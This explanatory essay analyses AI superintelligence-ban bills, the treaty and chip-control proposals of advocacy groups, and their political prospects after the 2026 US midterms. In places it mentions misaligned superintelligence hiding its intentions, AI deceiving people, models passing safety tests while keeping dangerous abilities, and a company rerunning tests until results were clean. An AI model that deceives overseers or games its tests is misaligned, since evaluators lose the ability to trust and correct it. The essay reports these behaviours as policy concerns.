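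Licensing would begin after the pause. A company would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or disabled. Executives and others who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

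#### The six traits

The permanent ban on precursors could affect more companies than the ban on superintelligence. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include an AI's ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, hack, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside or outside a company.

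Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its main objection rests on the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. If that is true, the bill would ban models that companies already use. Yet Casar told reporters that nobody was coming to take away their ChatGPT. Both statements could be true only if the department interpreted the list much more narrowly than the press release did.

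The evidence on research makes a narrow reading harder to defend. Reason cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the gain to the company's use of AI in its own research. A court might or might not call that "greatly" accelerating research.

Under ControlAI's British draft, a company could lawfully keep and use a very capable research model if people approved each stage. The American bill would forbid the capacity, however closely people supervised the model. In the worked case, the trial versions' clean test results might not help the company, because a model that refuses to hack when a tester asks may still be able to hack.

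#### Who advised on it and who endorsed it

ControlAI advised on the American bill, according to the Turkish news site Mynet, which credits *Time* magazine. That is a smaller role than it had in Britain, where it wrote the text. Miotti has cited the American bill as a sign of political momentum, while pointing out that ControlAI's own draft would not slow down all AI. The group therefore appears to have helped with a bill that contains both a ban it wants and a pause it left out of its own draft.

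The endorsements the sponsors publicized came from individuals. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. It mentions no endorsement from MIRI, CAIS or Palisade, and MIRI does not seem to have taken a public position since, but this does not show that any of them opposes the bill. MIRI's agreement is stricter than the bill in nearly every respect, while the CAIS Action Fund's requests are about keeping an American lead that a domestic pause would put at risk.

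Another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the danger but asked for "a more measured approach". It had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

### Trading chips or withholding them

The CAIS Action Fund wants to keep advanced chips from China. MIRI's proposed agreement would offer them to any country that joined and accepted monitoring. Miotti would use the West's control of the chip supply as leverage for bilateral agreements, which could mean either withholding chips or offering them.

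In March 2026 Sanders proposed another rule, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety, labour and environmental laws. It would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). China could in principle qualify by passing such laws, but the weakness of the idea is that a government can pass a law and not enforce it.

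Some chips already reach China despite the policy of withholding them. The Action Fund thinks smugglers diverted 140,000 chips there in 2024. If those chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 100 days. So American negotiators may be offering China something that it can partly get without a treaty, and the offer loses value as smuggling and Chinese production grow.

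An exchange also has a timing problem, because chips last for years but a government can break its promise the day after they arrive. To address this, MIRI's draft agreement would require any country that leaves to hand over or disable its larger clusters, but only force could make China comply. Renting chips would be safer than selling them. Chinese companies could use chips in a third country over the internet, and the owner could cut them off as soon as inspectors found a violation.

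The geofencing that the Action Fund supports would serve a similar purpose, since a chip that stops working outside its authorized location might also stop working if a treaty collapsed. Technology meant to deny access to chips would then also make trading them less risky. The Action Fund and MIRI could both lobby for geofencing and argue later about whether China should ever get the chips.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks tighter export controls would strengthen the American position if the country ever wanted an AI treaty with China. This is plausible if Washington is prepared to relax the controls in return for Chinese concessions. A government that has come to rely on the controls for its lead will be reluctant to relax them, and the Action Fund has not named any Chinese concession that would justify doing so.

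### Pacing or prohibition

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that their companies were prepared to slow down. Amodei suggested that governments begin with narrow agreements that every nation could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and a system for reporting dangerous incidents.

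Miotti replied that a slower path to superintelligence is still a path to superintelligence. Sanders made the same point with a driver who is heading for a cliff and ought to brake. They are right that pacing sets no end point, but delay is not worthless if researchers use the time. Let *M* be the number of years until AI becomes dangerous at the present speed, *N* the years of research needed to make it safe, and *k* the factor by which companies slow down. Pacing works if

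*k* × *M* ≥ *N*

Suppose *M* is three years. If the research needs five years, companies have to slow down by a factor of about 1.7. If it needs 30, they have to slow down tenfold, which would be hard to distinguish from a halt. This calculation also assumes that safety research keeps its present speed while everything else slows, and that no other country carries on as before.

The choice between pacing and prohibition therefore depends mostly on how long alignment will take. Wiblin wants the slowdown to come while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. Otherwise, he thinks, the companies will more likely than not build a misaligned superintelligence able to hide its intentions. Yet he asks for at least a slowdown, not necessarily a halt, and he does not think Congress has the supermajority needed for even a slowdown.

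The other disagreement is about who decides whether to pause. Altman told the Security Council that a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe would not be "remotely acceptable". Taken literally, that is an argument for stopping until somebody can show the chance is lower, but his company is not proposing to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists earlier pledges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and says none took meaningful steps to honour them. Altman says OpenAI has slowed down on its own before and will again. Both claims could be true if a company paused for weeks and then resumed.

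Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council that the race was "the product of choices". If so, governments can change it, but a company that slows down alone still loses customers to one that doesn't. This is the best reason for the companies to want a law, and a compulsory limit on the speed of development would satisfy them better than a ban. Sanders and Casar combine the two, with a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, though people who support one may not support the other.

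### Whether weak laws lead to strong ones

When legislators asked MIRI what to pass, it distinguished laws that would be easier to pass but less useful, "functioning more as stepping stones", from laws that would be harder to pass but would address the main danger. MIRI said it had much more to say about the second kind, and offered its draft treaty.

ControlAI has worked on both a smaller measure and a ban. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Sobel and other MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026, according to an EA Forum post, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which adds that ControlAI had started with no contacts in Parliament. Six months later, Sobel introduced the group's bill to ban superintelligence. Parliament has passed neither, so the example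 shows that small proposals can win over politicians, but not whether small laws lead to larger ones.

Some weak early laws have helped prepare the way for stronger ones, and others have blocked them. The first American federal law on air pollution, in 1955, mainly paid for research. Fifteen years later Congress required national limits on the main pollutants, and by then the government had scientists who could help set them. The cigarette labelling law of 1965 put a mild warning on every packet, but it also stopped the states and federal regulators from requiring a stronger one on packets and, for several years, from requiring any warning in advertisements.

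A law can prepare the way for stricter ones by building expertise, or block them by stopping other authorities from going further. The FRONTIER Act would do both. It would create a profession of outside assessors and give the Commerce Department experience with emergency orders, which would both be useful to a licensing regulator. But its pre-emption clause would prevent states from requiring their own audits and probably from requiring licences. Someone who wants stronger laws could reasonably oppose the bill as written but support it without that clause.

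Wiblin argues for small steps on different grounds. He expects that strong laws will have to wait for another event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. Willingness to act might then be 10 or 100 times greater, but the typical legislator involved would know much less about AI. People who had worked on modest bills would by then have the relationships and experience to write good laws quickly. He also expects the campaigners' message to be "ban superintelligence", because it is easy to explain.

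That would suit ControlAI, which already has drafts, but a rushed law would probably copy whatever definition was available. If a frightened Congress adopted the Sanders–Casar list unchanged, the department would have to work out which existing models the law had banned.

### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. By Wiblin's count, they will have at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Sanders and Casar had said their bill should be a top priority if that happened, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A House co-sponsor, Yassamin Ansari, repeated the demand after the election.

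Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill. Democratic committee chairs could then hold hearings on it, which a Republican Congress probably would not do, but hearings would not guarantee that it passes.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
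| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 40 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably clear the first hurdle. Getting past a veto is much harder, because Trump's executive order on AI rules out compulsory licensing before a model's release, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require approval.

Voters did not clearly ask for a ban. About 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot and about 33 restrictive ones passed, but Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the measures were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

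Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about the votes. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would stop only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, until people had more control over it. He thought some Republicans might support that. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

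Wiblin suggests three ways Congress could get around a veto. It could attach AI measures to the annual defence bill, which a President finds hard to reject. Senators could question nominees about AI before confirming them. Committees could, without any new law, make company staff answer under oath about which models they are training.

None of the organizations seems to have published a new list of demands for the incoming Congress in the two weeks after the election. Their existing requests have very different prospects. The chip controls sought by the CAIS Action Fund had support in both parties before the vote and might survive a veto. Committee chairs are now friendlier to ControlAI's draft bill, but it still needs support from the President or many Republicans. Palisade has no bill to promote, though committees that hold hearings will need the kind of evidence it produces. The election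 changed least for MIRI, because the President would negotiate the treaty or similar agreement it wants.

### What could be combined

Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest request for these groups to agree on. MIRI's agreement would give whistleblowers asylum, Palisade asked for a confidential channel to the government, and the Action Fund lists whistleblower protection among its priorities. Wiblin thinks a supermajority in Congress might support the idea. It would help under any of the regimes in the first table. If the company in the worked case had passed its tests only by rerunning them until the results were clean, an employee could report it, and no other part of the FRONTIER Act or SB 53 is as likely to reveal it.

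Chip tracking and research on verification would be useful to MIRI, ControlAI and the Action Fund. Governments could pay for this work now without deciding whether they want a halt, a ban or deterrence.

MIRI's staged path is harder to combine with the Action Fund's programme than it looks. The path begins with a promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Action Fund wants cyberweapons that could deter dangerous AI projects, and the strategy behind that request includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centres. Negotiators could exempt data centres from the promise, but probably not the power plants, because they also supply homes and hospitals.

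Security for model weights creates a similar conflict. Wiblin says nobody in Congress likes the possibility that China is stealing American models, and he expects majorities in both parties to support a law requiring companies to prevent it. MAIM depends on rivals being able to see into each other's laboratories, and Hendrycks and his co-authors advised companies against trying to keep out the best foreign spies. A strict security law would make American projects harder to watch, and so more alarming to Beijing, unless the two governments agreed on another way to inspect them.

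The most important shared concern is AI research that AI does by itself. MIRI wants development to stop well short of it, ControlAI's British draft would punish it, Hendrycks and his co-authors call an attempt ill-advised, and Casar would address it first. They draw the line in different places. Hendrycks worries about research done without people, and ControlAI about research that people have not approved at each stage. The Sanders–Casar bill covers any system that greatly speeds up research. If the company used its new model to write half the code for the next one while engineers approved every plan, only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly apply.
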